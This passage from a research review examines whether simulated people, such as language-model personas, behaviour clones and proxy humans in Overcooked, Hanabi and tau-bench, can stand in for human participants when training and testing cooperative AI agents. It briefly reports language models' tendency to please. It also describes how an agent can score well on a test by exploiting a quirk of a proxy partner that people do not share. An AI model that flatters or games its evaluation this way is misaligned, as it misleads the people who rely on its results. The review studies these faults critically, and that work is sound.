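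Only a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o made choices that did not differ significantly from the students' (p = .34). The researchers had trained it on data that reproduced the choices of the same 108 students, so the result shows that it could copy a known distribution, but not that it could predict an unknown one. It also illustrates their broader objection that fine-tuning needs plenty of human data, although researchers usually simulate people because they lack such data.

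Anthis and colleagues cite in reply the largest test they found, which covered 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the average effects had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the measured ones, compared with 0.84 for ordinary people's predictions. Two versions of GPT-3 had scored only −0.09 and 0.25, so accuracy improved quickly between generations. This is good evidence about averages, but accuracy fell substantially when the models had to predict results for particular groups, as critics of flattening would expect.

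They also suggest asking a model to forecast, as an expert, how a whole population will answer, instead of playing one person at a time. The results they cite for eliciting whole distributions are mostly poor so far. They also discuss models' tendency to please. GPT-4 trusts other players more than people do, and a simple instruction to trust them changes its behaviour but would not change a person's. A partner like that would make many cooperative agents look better than they are.

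The models that Gao and colleagues studied are now several generations old, so their exact choices are weak evidence of how current systems behave. But Liu and colleagues tested newer models and also found large errors in strategic games.

### Correcting a simulation with 200 people

The two sides disagree less about present practice than their papers' titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and exploring ideas. Wang and colleagues can accept them as a supplement to human participants, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that simulations can complement people but not replace them. Gao and colleagues would use simulations only to generate hypotheses.

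Researchers who need a reliable number can combine simulated and human participants. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Broska and colleagues on this approach. In one simple version, researchers measure the simulator's error against a small human sample, then subtract that error from the simulated result.

Suppose a developer wants to know how many users would accept an assistant's offer to take over half of a task (all the numbers here are invented). The simulator answers for 10,000 user profiles, and 71 per cent accept. The developer also asks 200 randomly chosen users, of whom 62 per cent accept, and runs the simulator on the profiles of those same 200, where it predicts 70 per cent. It overstates acceptance by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is

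71 + (62 − 70) = 63 per cent.

How precise this is depends on how often the simulator is wrong about individuals. Count acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, and let *D* be a person's answer minus the simulator's prediction for that person. The standard error is the square root of

Var(*D*)/200 + Var(prediction)/10,000.

If the simulator wrongly predicts acceptance for 9 per cent of people and refusal for 1 per cent, the bias is 8 percentage points and Var(*D*) is 0.10 − 0.08², or about 0.094. If the errors are 19 and 11 per cent, the bias is the same, but Var(*D*) rises to about 0.294.

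| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 71% | 0.5 points |
| 200 people alone | 62% | 3.4 points |
| Corrected, simulator wrong about 10% of people | 63% | 2.2 points |
| Corrected, simulator wrong about 30% of people | 63% | 3.9 points |

The estimate from the simulator alone looks the most precise but is the furthest from the truth. With the better simulator, the 200 people are about as informative as 480 would be without it. The worse simulator has exactly the same average error, but the developer would do better to ignore it. More refined versions of the method give a poor simulator less weight, so it does little harm.

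The correction does much less for small groups. A group that makes up 2 per cent of users would have about four members in the sample, and even with the better simulator, its standard error would be about 15 points. The developer has to recruit many more of its members to correct a misportrayal of the group. The method also corrects only the final estimate, not the simulated users' behaviour, so an agent that trains with them still learns from their errors.

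### Who is in the human recordings

Statistical correction moves an estimate towards the people in the sample, whoever they are. Human-derived models depend on their samples in the same way, and researchers often narrow those samples before training.

Carroll and colleagues discarded pairs of players who scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone. In Cramped Room the cut-off was 220 points in a game of about 1,200 steps, so a pair had to deliver at least 11 soups. In Asymmetric Advantages it was 280 points, or 14 soups. They list how many pairs remained, but not how many they removed for low scores.

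There are good reasons to exclude the weakest pairs, since some probably included someone who had stopped paying attention, and a clone that learns from about a dozen games can't learn well if many of them are like that. But other pairs may have included beginners or people who find fast keyboard games difficult, and a helpful agent most needs to cope with these players. Tests with the proxy human won't show whether it can, because the proxy learned from the same filtered recordings.

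Suppose agent A scores 200 with ordinary players and 40 with weak ones, while agent B scores 190 and 120. A scores higher with a proxy that represents only ordinary players. But if one player in five is weak, A averages 168 and B averages 176, so B is the better choice. Adding untrained and half-trained partners greatly improved the results of Fictitious Co-Play, and these partners may have supplied some of the weak play that filtered recordings lack.

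Recruitment narrows the sample further. Participants in Carroll and colleagues' trial were aged 20 to 59, with twice as many men as women. Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which supplied the participants for several Overcooked trials, reach only people who have internet access and choose to do short online tasks for money. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that 37 per cent of the world's population has never been online. In the Minecraft study, only five people supplied the recordings used for the human models.

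Even the human standard in the 11–20 game comes from one group, economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University. The 143 Americans whom Gao and colleagues recruited generally reasoned fewer steps ahead than these students. A model that matched the students perfectly would therefore misrepresent the Americans.

Critics of language models can fairly hold human datasets to the same standard. But a researcher can report who took part in an experiment and recruit the people who are missing, whereas nobody can list the writers whose text produced the way a language model portrays a blind person.

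### A say in the result

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that even a simulator with none of these faults could not replace participants, because taking part means more than supplying data. Kevin McKee, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped to develop Fictitious Co-Play.

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including three commercial products. Fourteen of the proposals promised greater speed, eight promised lower costs, eight promised more diverse data and six promised to protect people from harm. They regard many objections to these proposals as practical. For instance, models invent facts, and their information about public opinion dates from when they were trained, but better technology might solve both problems.

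Agnew and colleagues consider other conflicts inherent in replacing people with models. In their account, representing people means acting in their interests and responding when their views change, and including them means giving them some power over the outcome. A human participant can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. A simulated participant can do none of this unless the developer arranges it, so the developer controls both the questions and the answers. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the people being simulated belong to groups that science and technology have long excluded or exploited.

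They add that researchers understand participants partly by imagining themselves in the same position. If an alien entered a laboratory and knocked the computer mouse, recording a 2 on a seven-point scale, nobody could conclude that the alien had a preference. A similar doubt arises when a model trained to imitate people in a cooking game stops moving. A person who stops might be confused or politely waiting, and the researcher can ask which. The model may stop only because the recordings it was trained on contain many pauses.

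Participation in an experiment often gives people little power. Someone paid about $10 to play Overcooked cannot change what the research is for, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise such shallow participation. That person loses almost nothing if a model replaces them in one of a million training games. Simulation can also spare people harm, as in research on what to say to someone who is suicidal.

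The argument is stronger when the result decides something for the people being simulated. Koster and colleagues let real participants vote on the sharing rule. If they had relied only on the votes of virtual players, no real person would have agreed to the rule, even if the predictions had been perfectly accurate. The real participants had some say, but they could only choose between the rules on offer, not propose another or object to the goal of winning a majority.

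Anthis and colleagues mostly address whether accurate simulations are possible, so their case does not answer this objection. Agnew and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the people concerned help set a project's aims and then check whether their simulated substitutes represent them properly. This would give up some of the savings that make simulation attractive, but people could still say that the model is wrong.

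### Copies of identifiable people

Each of Park and colleagues' simulations portrays one particular person, unlike a clone trained on many players' moves. Anthis and colleagues suggest making such simulations more accurate by adding emails, messages and social media posts that the participant agrees to share. They also mention using text by friends, relatives and co-workers. The participant can consent to the use of their own messages, but not on behalf of everyone who wrote to them.

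Consent to an interview also may not cover everything a copy of the person can be used for. Someone may be happy for a model to predict their survey answers but not want it to stand in for them in tests of sales tactics. The copy can also answer questions the person would have refused to answer. A correct answer may reveal something private, and a wrong one attributes to the person an opinion they do not hold.

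The right to opt out that Agnew and colleagues defend is easier to honour when a simulation uses a person's interview transcript in the prompt than when a developer fine-tunes a model on the interview. With a prompt, the developer can remove the copy of the person by deleting the transcript. A fine-tuned model retains what it learned even after the file is deleted, so a full withdrawal may require training the model again.

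Most cooperative AI research can avoid the problem, since a training partner has to behave like a plausible person, not a particular one. Personal assistants are a harder case, because an assistant may need a model of its own user to help them. The user benefits from that model, but can object to it or correct it only if they know it exists and can see what it contains.

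## Why trials with real people disagree

Trials in Overcooked have produced conflicting results on whether human data makes agents better partners for people. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that it did, but Strouse and colleagues got better results without it in 2021. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* found in 2024 that human data helped in a harder kitchen. In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues trained an agent without human data that outperformed one trained with a human clone. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the trials.

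| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 114 | 80 | 40 |
| Kitchens | The five original layouts | The same five | Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter | The same two |
| Length of a game | 400 steps in one minute | 300 steps in one minute | One minute | – |
| Agents each person met | One type (between subjects) | Every type (within subjects) | Nine (within subjects) | Six (within subjects) |
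| Human data per kitchen, in single-player steps | About 36,000 | 12,000 | About 36,000 and 30,000 | None for the new agent |

A single-player step is one move by one player, so a two-player game of 1,200 steps supplies 2,400 of them.

### A clone with a third of the data

The human clones in the 2021 trial learned from much less data than those in Carroll and colleagues' trial. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen, which makes 12,000 steps when both players are counted. They used half to train the clone that served as a training partner and half to train the proxy human, so each clone had about 6,000 steps. Each of Carroll and colleagues' two clones had about 18,000.

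Strouse and colleagues understate the difference. They compare their 12,000 steps per kitchen with Carroll and colleagues' 18,000, but their figure covers both clones and Carroll's covers only one, so Carroll and colleagues had three times as many steps per clone.

A small sample can miss whole styles of play. Suppose one player in five prefers to go anticlockwise, and each record comes from a different person with an independent style. Strouse and colleagues' clone learned from the records of about five players per kitchen, so the chance that none of them prefers anticlockwise is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Carroll and colleagues' clone learned from about 16 records in a typical kitchen, so the chance is 0.8¹⁶, or 3 per cent.

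Strouse and colleagues noticed no difference in performance between their clones and the earlier ones. This is some evidence that the smaller sample did little harm, but a clone can score well after learning from a few competent players who all play the same way.

The 2021 trial, by contrast, had the larger supply of artificial partners. Its pool came from 32 self-play agents, while the 2024 trial built its Fictitious Co-Play pool from only eight. In 2024, the final agents also trained for 150 million steps when they used human data, but 100 million when they used artificial partners. These differences favoured artificial partners in the earlier trial and human data in the later one. A fair test would vary the number of recordings and the size of the pool within one trial, and no known study has done this with human participants.

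### Different answers in two kitchens

Even within the 2024 trial, results differed between kitchens. In Multi-strategy Counter, people scored 21 points more with the agent trained with a clone than with the one trained on the Maximum Entropy pool, but in Counter Circuit they scored 23 points less. The trial therefore supports human data over a good artificial pool in only one kitchen.

One possible reason is that the clones were better in the new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. Carroll and colleagues had already found that clones play Counter Circuit poorly. The recordings for Multi-strategy Counter also came from 38 short games, compared with 15 long ones for Counter Circuit, so they may have included more people despite containing fewer steps. However, the 2024 paper's appendix on earlier experiments lists only 11 games for Multi-strategy Counter and 37 for Counter Circuit, so it is unclear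 how much data each clone was trained on.

Chaudhary and colleagues' result does not settle the matter either. They compared their agent, GOAT, with an agent trained with a clone and with an unsteered version of GAMMA. They did not test it against the version of GAMMA steered towards human play with human recordings, which had scored highest in 2024. No published trial appears to have compared GOAT with that version since. Yang, Jeong and colleagues tested both methods with people in 2026, but trained them on artificial recordings only.

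Both trials included the unsteered agent, which allows a rough indirect comparison between steered GAMMA and GOAT. In Multi-strategy Counter, people scored about 5 per cent more with steered GAMMA than with the unsteered version, and 38 per cent more with GOAT. Dividing 1.38 by 1.05 suggests that people would score about 31 per cent more with GOAT than with steered GAMMA. In Counter Circuit, where GOAT had no clear lead over the unsteered agent, people might score more with steered GAMMA. This comparison assumes that two groups of participants, playing with separately trained agents, would have produced similar results.

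### One agent per person or several

The 2019 trial was also less able to detect differences between agents, because one type of agent may simply have had better players. Let σ_p be the standard deviation of skill between people and σ_g the variation between games by the same person. With *n* people per agent and one game each, the standard error of the difference between two agents is

√(2(σ_p² + σ_g²)/*n*) if different people play with each agent, and

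√(2σ_g²/*n*) if the same people play with both.

Suppose that σ_p is 30 points and σ_g is 20, and that 60 people test three agents. If each person plays with one agent, *n* is 20 and the standard error is 11.4 points. If everyone plays with all three, *n* is 60 and the standard error falls to 3.7. A true difference of 10 points would probably go unnoticed in the first design and be fairly clear in the second.

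Testing each participant with several agents creates a different problem, because people improve as they play. Scores in the 2024 trial rose over the session, and about half the participants described themselves as novices at Overcooked. The researchers randomised the order of the agents, which on average spreads this improvement evenly across them.

The trials also differ in how well people get to know an agent. Carroll and colleagues' participants played all five kitchens with the same type of agent, so they had some time to learn how it behaved. This may have narrowed the gap between good and poor partners. However, the researchers had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, so what participants learned in one may not have applied in another.

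### Human likeness or more varied situations

Even a perfectly designed comparison of scores would not explain why a clone helps. Carroll and colleagues suggested that their clone may have helped only because it behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, which led the agent into a wider range of situations.

They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way had the same trouble with people. But the population had only three members, which may have added very little variety. Strouse and colleagues cite earlier findings that populations of ten or fewer tend to give poorer and more variable results.

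The other reason is more persuasive. A planner can calculate a good move from any position, including unfamiliar ones. Carroll and colleagues' planner still scored far below the gold standard when it assumed an optimal partner but played with the proxy human. Wrong expectations about a partner can therefore lower the score even when unfamiliar situations are not a problem. However, the evidence covers only two kitchens, and much of the loss seemed to come from expecting the partner to move as fast as possible, so an agent may not need recordings to learn that people are slower.

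Strouse and colleagues' results give some support to the rival explanation. Their agent delivered more than twice as many soups with a proxy human when its training pool included untrained and half-trained partners. An untrained network leaves objects and players in unusual places, although it does not resemble any particular person.

Gessler and colleagues use a small guessing game to show how a lack of variety can look like a failure to coordinate. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb lights up and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Whichever button Alice presses, Bob can guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even.

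If there are ten buttons and each pair that trains together settles on one at random, Bob learns the meaning of only two of the 20 bulbs. With an Alice from another pair, he recognises the bulb one time in ten and otherwise guesses, so the average score falls from 10 points to 1. If Bob had instead trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he would get every answer right. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, the partner trained this way scored perfectly with every Alice, although random pressing is nothing like human behaviour.

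### New starting positions

To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play and paired them with one another. They then trained another ten, again only by self-play, but started each game from a position that might arise with a different partner. To collect these positions, they had every pair of agents play and saved every tenth step, and they repeated this ten times during training. Both groups trained for the same total number of steps.

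| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with own copy | With the other agents | Varied starts: with own copy | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already coordinated with one another without difficulty. In the other three, varying the starting positions greatly improved their scores with unfamiliar partners, and no pair failed completely. Gessler and colleagues therefore attribute most failures in Overcooked to unfamiliar situations, and consider the game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

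The results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Varied starts almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination, but only narrowed it from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Each agent had also trained on positions from games between the same ten agents, so its partners were not completely unfamiliar. Pairing it with an agent trained separately from all ten would have been a harder test.

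Gessler and colleagues informally tested the agents in Carroll and colleagues' public demonstration, including one trained with a human model. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood still in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. This suggests that unfamiliar situations are also a problem when agents play with people, and that the human model did not supply enough variety in training to prevent it. Gessler and colleagues did not run a formal trial with people, who may cause difficulties that other self-play agents do not.

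### Kitchens where partners have to communicate

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, where wide experience is not enough. Players see only the area around them, and the game chooses the recipe at random. A sign shows the recipe, but in the new kitchens only one player can see it, so the other has to learn it from their partner. The kitchens provide different ways to do this:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed player can press a button that reveals the recipe, at a cost in points.
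- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both players learn whether a delivery was correct and can gradually work out what each other's signals mean.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, so the uninformed player has to notice which ingredients the other puts in the pot.

The table gives average scores in the simpler version of each kitchen. The first column is for self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, and the others are for agents paired with separately trained agents of the same kind. Scores can be negative because a wrong delivery can subtract 20 points.

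| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that meant nothing to agents from other training runs. Varied starts helped a lot in Demo Cook, where a partner's actions have an obvious meaning, but the average score stayed negative in the other two kitchens. Scores varied widely between pairs. Fictitious Co-Play might have done better with a larger pool of training partners.

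This suggests that the original kitchens may be a poor test of the value of human data. Recordings can teach an agent which conventions people use, but knowing them helps little if an agent with enough varied experience can manage without that knowledge. It may help much more in a kitchen where a player has to interpret a signal. A trial with people in OvercookedV2 could test this by comparing an agent trained with a clone to one trained with an artificial partner that creates equally varied situations.

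Recent work uses both versions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) evaluates agents in the five original kitchens. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the simpler Demo Cook kitchen to test whether an agent can infer the recipe from what its partner carries and puts in the pot.

### People make up for a poor partner

Scores can also hide differences between agents because people compensate for a partner's weaknesses. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even when a person was blocking it and another route was free. The team's score recovered only because people learned to move aside.

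People can also do the agent's share of the work. Suppose a person and a good agent deliver five soups in a minute, and the person does the work for two of them. With an agent that does nothing, the person works as fast as possible and delivers four alone. The score falls by only a fifth because the person does twice as much work. This cannot happen in Forced Coordination, where neither player can deliver a soup alone, so scores there may be a better measure of the agent.

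Payment may strengthen the effect. Strouse and colleagues paid participants 10 cents per soup, which gave them a good reason to make up for a partner's failings. Some of Carroll and colleagues' participants seemed more interested in finding out how to make the agent fail.

### When people prefer the partner that scores no better

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), people played the card game Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly. But they clearly preferred SmartBot, rated it higher on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork, and generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively.

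This changes how to interpret Hu and colleagues' earlier trial, in which people scored far more with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent. Other-Play was a large improvement on a partner that people could hardly understand, but that did not make people like playing with it. One plausible reason is that an Other-Play agent can still learn conventions that a newcomer would not guess, whereas SmartBot follows rules that a person wrote.

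In the Overcooked trials, too, people's preferences did not always match the scores. Although the agents scored about the same, Strouse and colleagues' participants preferred the agent trained with a clone to the population-play agent, and Yang, Jeong and colleagues' participants in 2026 rated GAMMA above GOAT. In the 2024 trial, people rated the CoMeDi agent highly in Counter Circuit, even though they averaged only 57 points with it, compared with 76 with the Maximum Entropy agent.

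Participants' comments suggest that the scores don't measure everything people value in a partner. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study, who moved more slowly than the agents, liked partners that would accept ingredients from them. In the 2024 trial, one participant complained that the agent trained with a clone did everything itself, ignored the onions they had put out and got in their way. Such an agent may deliver plenty of soup while making the person's contribution pointless.

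Human data could therefore improve a partner in ways that the score does not measure. Participants preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-play agent, which is some evidence of this, but they liked the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which was trained without human data, slightly more than either.

Preferences are also an incomplete measure, since people may like a predictable partner that makes serious mistakes. Trials can also record how much work the person had to do. Laidlaw and colleagues counted participants' building actions in Minecraft, which shows directly whether an assistant saved them effort.

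## Can a simulated person test a cooperative system?

Developers who want to compare many agents, or to check every new version of one, usually test them with simulated people. A simulated test partner can agree with real people in four ways:

- It can predict a person's next action.
- It can resemble a person over a whole game or conversation.
- It can rank competing systems in the same order as tests with people.
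- It can give a system the success rate it would have with people.

A simulated person may do well on one measure and badly on another. Yang, Carroll and Dragan trained a clone that predicted individual moves with low error, yet two of these clones playing together never delivered a soup. Judges could not tell TRACER's simulated customers from real ones, but a fifth of the simulated customers made a different decision from the person they represented.

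A simulator can also rank agents correctly but misjudge their success rates, or estimate the rates closely but rank the agents incorrectly. Suppose agent A succeeds with 60 per cent of people and agent B with 63 per cent. A simulator that gives them 80 and 83 per cent ranks them correctly but overstates both rates by 20 points. One that gives them 62 and 61 per cent is off by only 2 points on each but ranks them in the wrong order.

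### The right average from two wrong numbers

Even an accurate overall success rate can hide errors. In this invented example, half of the tasks are hard and half are moderate.

| | Hard tasks | Moderate tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with people | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Success with the simulator | 30% | 80% | 55% |

The simulator is wrong by 10 points on both kinds of task, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel out. They don't cancel out if the agent's real work consists mostly of hard tasks. With four hard tasks for every moderate one, the agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time with people and 40 per cent with the simulator.

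Researchers can detect such errors by comparing success rates at each level of difficulty. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulator at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of tasks at that level. In the example it is 10 points. Because the errors cannot cancel, chance differences also add to it, so even a perfect simulator would usually score above zero in a study of limited size.

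### When the test partner resembles the training partner

In Overcooked, the usual simulated test partner is a proxy human, a model trained to imitate the players in recorded games. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* mapped the playing styles in its recordings and found that a proxy covered only some of them. An agent can therefore do well with the proxy but badly with people whose styles the proxy doesn't cover.

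The test becomes circular if the agent has also trained with a clone. Researchers usually build the training clone and the proxy from different recordings, but the two can still share design faults. Carroll and colleagues, for example, made their clones move at random after staying in place for three time steps. An agent that trains with such a clone could learn to stand still whenever the two block each other, because the clone soon moves away. This would also work with a proxy that follows the same rule, but a person might wait for the agent to move. The agent would then score well on the test by exploiting a rule that people don't follow.

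Artificial test partners can have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ZSC-Eval* that researchers often generate training and test partners by the same method, which makes the test easier than meeting a real stranger. Pairing agents from competing methods with one another can also be unfair, since some may have trained with partners very similar to those in the test.

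### Proxy humans kept behind a server

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) tries to provide a better human proxy for the card game Hanabi and to stop developers from training against it. Its organisers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the Hanabi website hanab.live. All the players followed the H-group conventions, a shared collection of techniques for giving and reading hints.

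The organisers first trained clones with a memory of the game so far, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for moving away from the clone. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ KL(clone ‖ proxy),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. This resembles the human-regularised policy in Diplomacy, but the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction. It becomes very large if the proxy almost rules out a move that the clone often makes, so the proxy has a strong reason to keep the clone's usual range of moves.

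Self-play made the proxies much more reliable than the original clones. Pairs of clones scored 19.0 to 19.6 out of 25, while pairs of finished proxies scored 22.6 to 23.0. With three players, the clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 66 to 76 per cent of games, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for the proxies.

The proxies predicted individual moves slightly less accurately than the clones. In two-player games, their most likely move matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, which was 3 points below the clones for one proxy and 8 points below for the other, but the person's move was among their four most likely 95 per cent of the time. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did (on 45 and 48 per cent of the turns when a hint was available, compared with 47 per cent) and had roughly as much information about the cards they played.

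These checks cover prediction and resemblance. The organisers also found that the proxies played well with the original clones, which suggests that the proxies kept the same conventions. But the organisers have not tested the proxies in games with people, which they describe as the ultimate validation. The proxies represent only players who know the H-group conventions, so a high score with them is weak evidence that an agent would play well with a beginner.

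The organisers keep the proxies on a server to prevent developers from tuning their agents to them. A team must register its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The organisers released only 3,079 human games for training, to encourage methods that need little human data.

The table shows average scores with the proxies. It also shows prediction error on unseen human games, which is lower when an agent assigns higher probability to the moves people made.

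| Agent | Trained on human games | Two-player score | Two-player prediction error | Three-player score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | No | 21.04 | 1.33 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | Yes | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
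| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | No | 9.91 | – | 14.62 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

The clone predicted people's moves best but was by far the worst partner, so anyone choosing an agent by prediction alone would have chosen the wrong one. The agent built as a best response to a clone was a good partner in two-player games, although it predicted people very badly.

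Off-Belief Learning, a zero-shot coordination method that uses no human data, got the highest two-player score. Circular testing can't explain this result, because the proxies came from human games and any advantage from a shared source would have gone to agents trained on such games. The organisers also trained a best response to a clone of their entire dataset, and it scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with one another. That advantage might partly explain this score, since the agent had learned from the same games as the proxies. But it also had far more data than its rivals, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

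DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, did better with three players than with two and ranked first in the three-player table, which did not include Off-Belief Learning. It played only 100 games in each setting. Its two-player score fell to 5.43 without a description of the conventions.

### Test partners who need different responses

ZSC-Eval needs no recordings because it generates test partners with different preferences. As in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, each partner gains or loses points for certain events and trains with a companion that receives only the game's normal reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues limit the size of these bonuses and penalties and the number of events that count. They also give each partner the normal reward, so that it is still rewarded for completing the task. The companion learns an approximate best response to the partner's behaviour.

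They then choose a varied subset of these partners. Two partners who behave differently may need exactly the same help, so testing an agent with both adds little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the companions' behaviour. They describe each companion by how often it causes each event and calculate the similarity between every pair. The diversity of a set is the determinant of the table of similarities. For two companions with similarity *c*, on a scale where a perfect match is 1, this is

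1 × 1 − *c* × *c* = 1 − *c*².

If both partners need the same response, *c* is 1 and the diversity is 0. If *c* is 0.5, the diversity is 0.75. The researchers favour sets with high diversity and add some less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

The companions also provide a standard for scoring. A score of 54 with a slow partner, where the best possible is 60, may be a better result than 120 with a fast partner, where the best possible is 200. ZSC-Eval measures how close an agent comes to the best response, much as Carroll and colleagues compared their agents with a "gold standard".

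Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested existing methods with people in Overcooked and report that the results were consistent with ZSC-Eval's. This supports using ZSC-Eval to rank those methods in similar kitchens. However, its test partners are probably more familiar to agents trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play than to agents trained by other methods, because ZSC-Eval and Hidden-Utility Self-Play use rewards of almost the same form. Both also depend on the designer listing the right events.

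### Simulated customers in τ-bench

For AI assistants, much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer service tasks. A language model plays the customer according to written instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat for particular models, but will exchange only the thermostat if no keyboard has all the right features. The agent can look up and change orders in a database, and it must follow the company's policies. The agent succeeds if the final database exactly matches the expected one and the agent's messages contained all the information the customer needed.

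In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate across all the retail tasks was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator can therefore change the result by about 9 percentage points, as much as a real improvement in the agent might.

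They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o had already attempted each task five times, playing both customer and agent. They chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50 per cent.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, less than 5 points below the simulated average, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, its success rate with people was 39.0 per cent.

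Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a 20 per cent success rate has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks were probably in the lowest group through bad luck, and the same simulator would have done better on a second attempt. If every underlying success rate was equally likely beforehand, a task with *k* successes in five attempts has an expected rate of (*k* + 1)/7. That is 14 per cent for the hardest tasks, so chance could explain almost half of the gap between 0 and 30.8 per cent. For the tasks at 60 per cent, the expected rate is 57 per cent, still far above the 39.0 per cent that people achieved.

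### Whom the simulated customer resembles

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table gives the results for people aged 18 to 34.

| Group | Calibration error, in points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
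| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulator matched speakers of African American and Indian English least closely. But each group supplied only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty, so a single success rate has a standard error of up to 10 points. By a rough calculation, the difference between 13.0 and 18.9 is about as large as its standard error. Success rates also did not differ significantly between countries.

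The evidence for a gap between the American groups is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American English. The gap remained significant when the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task (p < .001). The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively, and a developer who tested only with the simulator would not have seen the gap in success rates. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though only 22 of them spoke African American English.

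The cause of the gap is less clear, because race and dialect coincide in this sample and the study did not isolate the effect of the messages' wording. Dialect may explain only part of the gap.

The simulator also changed the apparent reasons for failure. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5 per cent of the failures with people. When the customer was a person, the main cause was usually the customer, who might misunderstand a request or follow only some of the instructions. A developer who relied on the simulated failures might therefore improve how the agent carries out orders but neglect how it handles confusion. However, the experiment itself may have caused some of the confusion, because participants had to remember written instructions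 about what they wanted and real customers do not.

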